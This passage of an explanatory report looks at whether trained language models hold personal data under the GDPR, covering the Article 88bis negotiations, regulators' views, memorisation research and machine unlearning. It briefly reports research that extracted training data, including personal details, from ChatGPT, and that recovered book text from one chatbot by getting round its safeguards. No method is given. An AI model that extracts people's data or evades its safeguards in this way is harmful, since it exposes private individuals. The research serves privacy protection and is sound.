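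Under the Council's exception, Marta might have no right to ask a company that buys ready-made training data to delete her chats, if the company received them in pseudonymised form and could not identify her. Contractors who rate chats on a provider's instructions would still fall under the GDPR, because the exception does not cover companies that process data on another's behalf.

Companies could also more easily refuse access requests they considered unfounded or excessive. That would make it harder for someone to find out what a provider holds before asking it to delete anything.

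### The arguments over Article 88bis

According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Irish presidency argued that the changes would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. Industry groups had pressed for this, and in June FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a joint industry statement, urged the Council not to put speed ahead of competitiveness. The same month, Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was cutting back the reform and leaving more to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made it necessary. His objection has some force for providers, since under the current case-by-case test a company may not know whether a regulator agrees with its balancing of interests until after it has trained the model.

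noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally outweigh people's rights, including those of people who had never been customers, and that the provision would cover data people entered decades ago. It dismisses the added reference to Article 21 because the right to object applies to legitimate interest anyway. It also expects large American companies to benefit most, since few European firms have as much data or capital. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European teachers' unions, urged governments to reject the provision because it would let large technology companies train on students' and teachers' data.

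noyb goes too far when it describes such processing as automatically lawful, if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives. The digital rights network EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a more careful version of the argument, namely that a special rule risks creating a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. A regulator that wanted to prohibit a particular training run would then have to explain why the general approval in Article 88bis did not settle the matter. In a dispute like Ilse's, the provider would start from a stronger position even though her rights had the same wording as before.

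The EDPB took a position between these two. According to Agence Europe, in February 2026 it and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the Commission's AI provision on condition that it came with safeguards. That fits with the EDPB's 2024 opinion that legitimate interest could already justify training in some cases. On this view, the safeguards matter more than the new article, and it is a real loss that the Council chose the ordinary right to object instead of an unconditional one.

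Spain wanted companies to still have to justify their use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Some countries had also lobbied for the reference to Article 21, which the Irish presidency added shortly before the final vote.

Sources disagree on how Germany voted. noyb wrote that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more specific and fits with Germany having held up a vote a few weeks earlier. noyb may have been thinking of the AI provision, which Germany wanted to take further. The vote was on the whole package, and Germany's complaints were about cookies, trade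 secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

Germany's opposition was therefore not a defence of people in Ilse's position. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), the German government had asked, in its comments on the September draft, for limits on the rights to information, correction and deletion that people have against AI companies. As Cornelißen describes it, the Council's position has no such general limits, but the idea could return in the negotiations.

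The European Parliament has not yet decided. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree on the basics. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

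Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Until they agree and the changes take effect, Ilse's objection falls under the current Article 21, and a provider cannot reject it by citing Article 88bis.

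## Whether a trained model contains personal data

If Ilse's objection reaches OpenAI after a model has finished training, its effect depends on whether the model's weights count as personal data. If they do, her rights cover the model itself, and OpenAI has to change it, filter it or justify a refusal. If they do not, an erasure request covers only the training set and the answers, so OpenAI would have to delete the newspaper article from its text collection and deal with what ChatGPT tells her neighbours.

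Whether a model contains personal data also matters if the provider broke the law during training. The EDPB considers that if the provider can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect whether running it is lawful. If the weights retain personal data, regulators have to decide case by case how far the breach affects later use. A company that deploys someone else's model should then check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

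### The Hamburg argument

The best-known argument that a model's weights contain no personal data comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg. Models work with tokens, most of them shorter than a word. In the authority's example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), the name is split into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". According to the authority, the model stores only how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, and not the name as a unit. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" (German for "effort").

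The authority compares these pieces with what the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those had a "targeted association" with a particular person or their property. A fragment like "ller" has none, and in the authority's view neither do the learned links between fragments. It concludes that the information in a model does not "relate" to anyone, so it does not need to consider how easily somebody could identify a person from it.

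Researchers had already made models reproduce parts of their training data. The authority responds that a model can produce a true sentence about someone by coincidence, which an outsider cannot rule out without the training set. It adds that extraction takes expertise and money, and that bypassing a provider's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. Under the CJEU's case law, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort.

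The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's whole training set the way the right key restores an encrypted file.

Hamburg's position would still leave Ilse with some rights. Training must comply with the GDPR, and people can ask to access, correct or erase their data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. But the duty to keep data accurate would not apply to the weights, and storing a copy of the model would not count as processing personal data.

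### The Danish view

The Danish Data Protection Agency had reached a similar conclusion nine months earlier in *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities* (2023). It compared a model to a statistical report, which is produced by processing personal data but contains only conclusions and totals. The agency acknowledged that attackers can sometimes work out whose data a developer used. It would treat a successful attack as a possible data breach, but did not think the risk of such an attack made the model personal data.

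In January 2024 the agency applied this to a language model that the municipality of Sønderborg wanted to publish. The model was the basis for software that Sønderborg was developing with other Danish municipalities to find names, identity numbers and other confidential details in case files, so that staff could remove them before releasing documents. The project had trained the model on text from municipal websites. The agency found that data protection law did not in principle prevent publication, but told Sønderborg to secure the model or take it offline if it learned of attacks that re-identified people.

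The Danish government's legal adviser assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot for government offices in Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025). It distinguished tools that mark names in documents from chatbots that answer questions about people. It accepted the comparison of a model with a statistical report as a starting point, but thought it needed qualifying for large language models, which can plainly reproduce personal data. It expected that courts would most likely find that the models behind Copilot, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, contain personal data. Part of its evidence came from OpenAI's own safety tests, which found that GPT-4.5 could produce unsafe answers containing sensitive personal data.

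The adviser still concluded that government offices could lawfully use Copilot for the planned tasks, though it saw some legal risk because there were few decisions to rely on.

### The EDPB's test

The EDPB's December 2024 opinion does not accept the Hamburg position as a general rule. Information from a training set can remain "absorbed" in the weights, the EDPB explains, even if it no longer looks like the original text. A model that someone trained on personal data may still be anonymous, but only if two things are both very unlikely:

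- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training set, so a provider cannot rely on an average. If a model has memorised one private person's home address and anyone can get it to write that address, the model is not anonymous, even if it has memorised nothing about millions of others.

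The number of times a question is asked also matters. If a model reveals a particular fact in one answer out of a hundred, the chance that the fact appears at least once in 50 answers is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A provider that asked once and didn't see the fact would have learned very little about whether the model can reveal it.

The assessment covers all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and access to additional information. The EDPB would expect a model that only a company's employees can use to be tested differently from one that the public can use. It also asks regulators to consider direct access to the weights, which matters most for models that anyone can download. An output filter may stop ChatGPT from giving a user an address, but it doesn't limit what someone with the weights could extract.

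The EDPB treats some models as containing personal data without any testing. Its examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A regulator could argue that the second example describes ChatGPT, which answers questions about politicians. OpenAI could reply that it designed its models for general use and that answering such questions is a side effect. The EDPB seems to have had narrower systems in mind, since it discusses other models separately.

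### What a provider has to document

A provider that calls its model anonymous has to be able to back this up. The EDPB would ideally like regulators to find records of:

- the sources of the training data, including relevant web addresses, and the measures taken for each source
- any data protection impact assessment (a study of the risks to people), or the reasons for not doing one, and the data protection officer's advice
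- the measures against identification at each stage of the model's life
- the amount of training data compared with the number of weights, and how this affects the model
- who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- what the provider told the companies that deploy the model about the remaining risks

None of these is conclusive on its own. Passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resisted those attacks. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the provider took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the provider breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The regulator does not need to extract anyone's data from the model to make this finding.

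This shifts much of the practical burden away from people like Ilse. As Hamburg points out, outsiders like her cannot check an answer against the training set. But OpenAI is the one claiming that its model is anonymous, and it has the weights, the staff and the training set, unless it has deleted the training set.

The EDPB's criteria for anonymity may soon change. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, would replace 2014 guidance that its opinion on AI models partly relies on. The public consultation ran until 30 October. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), information can be anonymous under the draft either because it does not relate to a person or because nobody can identify the person. Hamburg's main argument relies on the first ground, and its argument about the effort of extraction relies on the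 second.

### The CNIL and Germany's federal regulator

The CNIL applies the EDPB's test and is more specific about chatbots. It considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) proposes a method for providers to work out whether their model falls under the GDPR.

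Hamburg's view is not the position of all German regulators either. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when launching a consultation on AI models that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

### Data that only some people can link to a person

In September 2025, in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), the CJEU ruled on the related question of whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form.

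The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data is then not personal for that recipient. The ruling concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that their definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025) describes the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

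For AI models, this could mean that the same weights are personal data for the company that trained them and anonymous for one that only uses them. OpenAI can compare an answer with its training set, while a hospital that runs a downloaded model to shorten its own reports has no training set and no reason to ask about a teacher in Ghent. The law firm VISCHER makes a similar argument in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to type in a particular application.

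The argument is limited because the protection in the SRB case came from separating the comments from the names. If a model completes a sentence about a named person with her town and her old dispute, the answer identifies her without a separate key, to the hospital as easily as to OpenAI. The ruling therefore helps companies whose use of a model makes such answers very unlikely, but it helps little with a public chatbot, where users ask about named people every day.

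The court also held that personal opinions are by their nature closely linked to the person who expresses them. This fits badly with Hamburg's narrow reading of "relate", which depends on identifiers similar to a licence plate, but it doesn't settle whether a model's weights relate to anyone.

### How much models memorise

Researchers measure memorisation by comparing a model's output with its training data. A long word-for-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but a match on a short fact might be.

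In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document.

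Personal data can still be extracted from a chatbot after safety training. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. The Hamburg DPA objects that the $200 leaves out the researchers' time and expertise, and the nine terabytes of text they needed to check the results. That objection is fair for a curious neighbour, but less convincing for a criminal who wants phone numbers and can check them by calling.

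Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training set about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model is therefore much more likely to reproduce a local story that ten websites copied than one that stayed on the newspaper's own site.

Larger models also memorise more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models of different sizes the start of passages from their training set and counted how often the models completed them word for word. The share rose with the size of the model, the number of times the passage appeared in the training set and the length of the opening. The largest model, with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set.

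However, there is a limit to how much a model can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

As a rough estimate, a model with 100 billion weights could hold about 360 billion bits, or 3.6 bits per weight. If its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that would leave 0.024 bits per token, or about 14 bits for an article of 600 tokens. Storing a random nine-digit phone number takes about 30 bits. Such a model could not have memorised everything it was trained on, and most of what it learned must be general patterns.

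But models use more of this capacity on some texts than on others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested how well models that anyone can download had memorised various books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel so well that, given the preceding text, it would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, the share was 0.13%. An older Meta model of nearly the same size had memorised only about 4% of the Harry Potter book, so the number of weights alone does not determine how much of a book a model memorises.

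Commercial chatbots can memorise books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, without getting round their safeguards. They recovered about 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards. They got only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. That low figure is evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but little evidence about what the weights contain. It would help OpenAI on the part of the EDPB's test that concerns questions to the chatbot, but not on the part that concerns direct extraction.

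### Famous people and private people

Books are a convenient test because researchers know the exact text. Facts about people are harder to test, because a model can guess them.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models and involved several hundred EU residents. The models confidently produced many kinds of personal data about well-known people. For ordinary people, GPT-4o produced 11 kinds of detail with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. A model can often infer these from a name alone, so this accuracy is weak evidence of memorisation. Getting an unusual detail right, such as the year of Ilse's dispute, would be stronger evidence.

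The difference fits the results on repetition, since a prime minister's date of birth appears on thousands of pages and a retired teacher's dispute on one or two. None of these studies establishes for what share of private people a current chatbot has memorised a fact, so Ilse's data may or may not be in the weights. Her not being famous doesn't rule this out, because the GPT-2 results include people who were not famous.

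### Two copyright rulings on the same technology

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, and in November 2025 two of them reached different results within a week.

The Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely faithfully in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts. The court held that the models did contain the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the models held them only as probability values.

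The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by supplying the image generator Stable Diffusion in the UK. UK law restricts dealing in an "infringing copy", and the judge held that the model was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty had argued that making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, not that the weights contained its photographs.

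The rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to, and a judge could agree with both. The Munich court had evidence that specific texts came out of the model. In the London case, both sides accepted that the model did not contain the works.

The Munich court's reasoning about storage carries over to data protection. If probability values can contain a song, there is no technical reason why they cannot contain a person's address. The legal tests differ, though. Copyright protects a particular expression, so GEMA had to show recognisable lyrics. The GDPR protects personal information in any wording, so model weights can fall under it more easily. But it is harder to prove that they do, because a model can produce a short fact by chance but not a whole verse. Neither judgment binds a data protection regulator. GEMA's songs were also famous, so the ruling is not evidence that a model has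 memorised something obscure, such as an article about a school board.

### Which parts of the Hamburg argument hold up

The Hamburg data protection authority is right that a model is not a database and that its training set cannot be recovered in full, and the capacity estimate supports this. The authority is also right that a plausible answer about someone does not prove that the model memorised data about them. Most private people will find memorisation the hardest point to prove.

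The argument from tokens is much weaker. The letters and digits in a telephone directory are not about anyone either, and the personal data is in their order. A model that reliably puts a name, a street and a number in the right order has kept that order in its weights. If the model is likely enough to produce the same address again and again, it no longer matters to the person who lives there that, as Hamburg could answer, the directory lists the entry and the model only makes it likely.

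The argument from effort depends on whose data it is. Anyone can obtain facts about a public figure by asking an ordinary question, while extracting a private person's data may take a skilled attacker, who might still fail. This is a reason to assess each model and each kind of use, as the EDPB does, rather than adopt a general rule that language models store no personal data.

The GDPR probably applies to the model behind ChatGPT, if only because of what it has memorised about public figures, but that does not establish that the model holds anything about Ilse. OpenAI could admit that the GDPR applies and still rely on Article 11 to argue that it cannot find her data in the weights. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this argument, read too broadly, could become a loophole for refusing nearly every request.

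The CNIL has guidance on what the provider should tell her in that case. If the provider's tests show that the model has memorised her data, the provider must confirm this and, if she asked for a copy, give her examples of the answers that contain it. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the provider should tell her that it is possible. If the provider still has the training set and finds the article there, it should confirm that it used her data for training and that the model may have stored it.

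## Removing a person's data from training sets and trained models

Suppose OpenAI accepts Ilse's objection and agrees to erase the newspaper article about her school dispute. It can delete the article from its training set, so models it trains later will not learn from that copy. Removing what an existing model learned from the article is much harder. Retraining the model without the article does this reliably but is extremely expensive, and cheaper methods often leave information behind.

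### Finding and deleting the text

The provider does best to start from the article's web address, because a search for Ilse's name would miss pages that misspell it or call her "the teacher", as well as turning up her namesakes. From there, a thorough deletion takes several steps:

1. The provider looks up the address in its index of scraped pages, if it has one, or searches for a distinctive sentence from the article.
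2. It looks for copies, since other sites may have reprinted the article and a forum may have quoted half of it. Software finds identical text easily, but finding rewritten versions takes a looser comparison that also returns false matches.
3. It checks that doubtful pages are about this Ilse, using details such as the town, the school and the year.
4. It deletes the pages from the raw collection and from every processed version. Developers clean, filter and label text before training, so one article may exist in several forms.
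5. It stops its crawler from collecting the pages again.

The CNIL recommends that providers prepare for namesakes by telling people which extra details, such as a photograph or a recording, would help identify them. If the provider mistakenly deletes a page about a different Ilse, the model loses one page and probably nobody notices. If it sends that page to our Ilse in answer to an access request, it discloses a stranger's data, so access requests need a more careful check than deletion requests.

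To keep the article out in future, the provider has to store some record of it. If it blocks only the web address, its crawler may still collect a reprint from another site. If it blocks Ilse's name, it loses pages about other people with the same name, who may include public figures. A fingerprint of the text, a short code computed from it, would catch identical copies at any address without storing her name, but would miss a rewritten version. The CNIL encourages developers to let people object before collection and mentions rejection lists as one way to do this.

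The CNIL now asks developers to keep fewer of the records that make such searches possible. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) required developers who scraped the web to keep the address of each page, so that they could tell people where their data came from. The version in force since January 2026 calls only for sufficient documentation of the sources. Under Article 11, it also allows developers who cannot identify people in a training set to discard the set rather than keep it just to answer later requests. However, a developer who does so can no longer retrain the model without Ilse's article.

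### Why deletion affects only later models

A provider trains a model through many small updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that once an update uses a document, every later update depends indirectly on that document. Deleting the document from storage afterwards does not change the weights.

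Many companies therefore delete the source data, exclude it from future training and leave existing models unchanged. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends this practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit a record's exclusion from future training, but nobody can yet reliably verify its removal from a finished model.

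That guarantee holds only if the next model is trained from scratch. If the company continues training the old model instead, the new one starts with whatever the old one learned from Ilse's article. Grasshoff and colleagues describe models that learn continually as a branching chain in which each version depends on all the earlier training data. Ilse should therefore ask the provider whether it will train its next model from scratch, as well as whether it has deleted the article.

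### What counts as unlearning

The training program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the documents, so two runs on the same text produce different models. Training without Ilse's article could therefore have produced any of a range of models, some more likely than others.

Under Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, unlearning is exact if training on the article and then removing it leads to the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as never training on it.

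Nobody can confirm from a model's weights that a person's data has been removed. Shrishak (2025), in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report that the EDPB published without adopting its views, notes that different training data can lead to similar weights. A regulator would instead have to check the procedure the provider followed.

Approximate unlearning allows the two ranges of models to differ by a limited amount. Let U be the model that the unlearning method produces and R a model that the provider retrains without the article. The method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models:

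- Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ
- Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

Suppose S is the set of models that would link Ilse to a school dispute, and that 1% of retrained models would do so by chance. With δ = 0, at most 1.1% of unlearned models may do so if ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7% if ε = 1. If ε = 5, the bound is 148%, so it sets no limit. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes ε as a cap on how much information about a person someone can extract from the model, and δ as the allowed chance that this guarantee fails. Exact unlearning corresponds to ε = 0 and δ = 0.

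Few methods come with such a guarantee for the kind of training that chatbots need. Most proofs assume a simpler mathematical problem with a single best solution. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several methods with and without guarantees. They repeatedly trained a model on a random half of some candidate batches of data and applied the unlearning method to those batches. They then tried to tell from the finished model which of the candidate batches it had trained on. If unlearning works, these guesses should be little better than chance.

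The audit found only very small lower bounds on ε for the certified methods, which is consistent with their guarantees. For common uncertified methods, such as training in reverse on the data to be removed, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 to 60, and an ε of 50 already offers no meaningful protection. The experiments used a collection of small images and text by Shakespeare. Both are tiny compared with a chatbot's training set, so the results do not establish that the certified methods would work at that scale.

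Differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of each record during training, does not replace unlearning either. The limit is always above zero, because a model cannot learn from records that have no influence on it. Shrishak suggests combining the technique with retiring the model and training a new one once enough people have asked for erasure.

### Retraining, and how to make it cheaper

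According to Shrishak, the way to effectively implement the rights to correction and erasure is to delete the model and retrain it without the person's data. The CNIL also considers retraining the most effective technique. The objection is that retraining is expensive. To remove Ilse's 600-token article from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a provider would have to process 25 billion tokens for each one it removed. It would also have to repeat the later stages of training and its safety tests, because the new model would not behave exactly like the old one.

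Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation than retraining the whole model, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training set into shards, with each document in only one, then trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Within a shard, it adds the data slice by slice and saves the weights before each new slice. To remove a document, it goes back to the weights saved just before that document's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there, without the document. The other models never used the document, so the result meets the exact definition.

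If the training data is split into 20 equal shards, with one model trained on each, a single deletion means retraining one model, or 5% of the system. A random deletion has a 95% chance of missing any particular shard, so the chance that 100 deletions all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, 100 deletions therefore affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^100) shards, or about 19.9.

| Random deletions handled together | Shards affected, out of 20 | Share of the system to retrain |
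|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

These figures don't include slicing, which saves at most about another third of the computation on average for a single deletion. Handling requests one at a time would take more computation, because 100 separate retrainings of 5% each equal five full trainings of the system.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear once there are more than about three requests per shard. They cite research that puts deletion requests in practice at around one for every million data points, which they find encouraging. But in a training set of a billion documents, that rate would mean about 1,000 requests, far more than 20 shards can handle. Even for Ilse's single request, the provider would have to retrain eight shards on average if ten websites had copied the article and the copies had landed in random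 shards.

Using more shards would speed up retraining but reduce quality, since each model would learn from less data. On two simple classification tasks, SISA with 20 shards made retraining 4.63 and 2.45 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. A chatbot's task is much harder than labelling photographs, and its provider would also have to run 20 models to write each answer.

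A more practical variant is to shard only part of the training. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model trained on public images and used ten shards only for the later training, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. A chatbot provider could similarly shard only the training on users' chats, which would reduce the retraining needed to remove Marta's. This would not help Ilse, whose article is part of the earlier stage.

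### Approximate methods for language models

Approximate methods briefly continue training the finished model towards a different goal. The provider prepares a forget set, such as texts and questions about Ilse, and usually a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. It then adjusts the weights to reduce two penalties, one for still reproducing the forget set and one for getting worse on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods, which differ mainly in the first penalty.

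**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training on the sentence "Ilse fell out with the school board" makes the model more likely to write "board" after "Ilse fell out with the school". Gradient ascent makes it less likely, and does the same for every other word in the forget set. The method has no built-in stopping point, so continued updates can damage the model's general ability to write. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit this damage.

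**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** compares the current probability of each forget-set answer with its probability under the original model. As the current probability falls below the original, the updates shrink towards zero. NPO gave a better balance than gradient ascent in tests with a seven-billion-weight Llama model.

**Representation misdirection (RMU)** changes the list of numbers that one layer of a language model passes to the next as it processes text. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text from the forget set produces numbers close to a fixed random list, while text from the retain set still produces the original numbers. The later layers then receive little useful information about the forget set.

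**Parameter editing** tries to find the weights that hold the information to be removed and changes only those. A method called PISCES uses an additional tool to break the model's internal signals into features, finds those that match a concept and edits the corresponding weights. This did less damage to other knowledge than competing methods, but it depends on finding the right features, and a model that has them for a famous singer probably won't have them for a retired teacher.

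All of these methods need a forget set, so the provider has to know what the model might output about the person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) proposes measuring what a model holds about an individual and building the forget set from the results. Its method relies on entries in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and Ilse would not have an entry there. To remove her from the model, her provider would have to compile a small file of information about her and delete it afterwards.

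Xu and colleagues also show how much the ranking of methods depends on the scoring. In one comparison, a variant of NPO beat RMU when researchers combined scores for memorisation, privacy and general ability. When they left out privacy, gradient difference moved ahead. A provider's claim to have used the best available method therefore means little unless the provider also says what it measured.

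### Tests with people

Several benchmarks test whether a model can "forget" people:

| Benchmark | People to forget | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | The balance between forgetting and general ability |
| RWKU | Famous real people | Whether closely related facts survive |
| WPU | People with Wikipedia biographies | Whether the model makes up new facts, and whether related facts survive |
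| ShadowBench | Real people in technology, tennis and acting | Whether the model still connects facts about a person when the question leaves out the name |

Invented authors make a clean test because researchers can compare the result with a model that was never trained on them. But researchers add these authors to a finished model shortly before the test, whereas Ilse's article was one of billions of documents in the original training. A method that removes information about the invented authors may therefore fail to remove what the model learned from Ilse's article.

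The newest of the four is the most demanding for a person who wants to disappear from a model. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person without naming them and asks the model to pick another fact about the same person from several options. For example, the question may describe the Hyperloop transport concept, and the right option may concern the brain-implant company Neuralink. To answer from memory, the model has to connect both to Elon Musk.

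Researchers applied three unlearning methods to two open models with eight billion weights, using 300 questions and answers about Musk as the data to be forgotten. They tested the models only on questions that the originals had answered correctly. They had both models write out their reasoning before each answer and counted how often Musk's name appeared in that reasoning.

| Model | Right answers without the name | Musk's name in the reasoning | Right answers about similar subjects |
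|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 after NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3, original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 after gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |

When asked about Musk by name, the altered Qwen3 model gave answers much less like the correct ones, but his name still appeared in its reasoning in more than 90% of cases. A test of the answers alone would have missed this. Llama 3 stopped producing his name, but it also got about half of the questions on similar subjects wrong.

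Maharjan and Liu repeated the test with NPO on other people. For well-known people, the name appeared in the model's reasoning in more than 74% of cases. For less-known people it never appeared, yet the model still chose the right fact in 60% to 90% of cases. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice, although the researchers had removed obvious clues, such as pronouns and wrong options from a different era. All the people had substantial Wikipedia articles, so the results may not apply to someone like Ilse. They do suggest that a provider should test her name and also ask about "the teacher in Ghent who fell out with the school board".

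### How removed information can return

An approximate unlearning method can pass its tests and still fail later without anyone attacking the model. To make models cheaper to run, companies often compress them by storing each weight with fewer digits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains how this can undo unlearning. Suppose the method changes a weight from 0.312 to 0.334, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears and the model again behaves much as it did before unlearning.

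The effect of compression on unlearning depends on how strong the compression is. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that, in tests on a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, compression to 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 values, undid much of the unlearning for most methods. Compression to 8 bits, which allows 256 values, changed the results little. Unlearning by gradient ascent survived even 4-bit compression, but only because its changes were so large that they badly damaged the model.

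Newer unlearning methods work better after compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), word-for-word memorisation of news articles rose by 4.69 points after 4-bit compression but stayed low, at 5.79. The score for knowledge of the articles' content rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. Neither score rose for books. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method resisted recovery at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. A provider that relies on unlearning should therefore test the compressed version that its customers use.

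A small amount of further training on related text may also restore answers that the original training left in the weights, and researchers use this "relearning" as a standard test. Some methods train the model to resist simulated attempts to recover the information, but this does not prove that it will resist other attempts. Providers update their models regularly, so a deletion that works at first may fail after a later update. Xu and colleagues recommend retesting earlier deletions after each new one.

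The information may also return from outside the weights. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when one part of a system has removed the information but another still supplies it. If Marta's old address has gone from her saved memories but remains in a stored answer, the chatbot can repeat it. Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers removed records from both a medical model's weights and its separate memory. Searches of the memory no longer found the records, but the model still answered 73% of the related questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much the model had retained.

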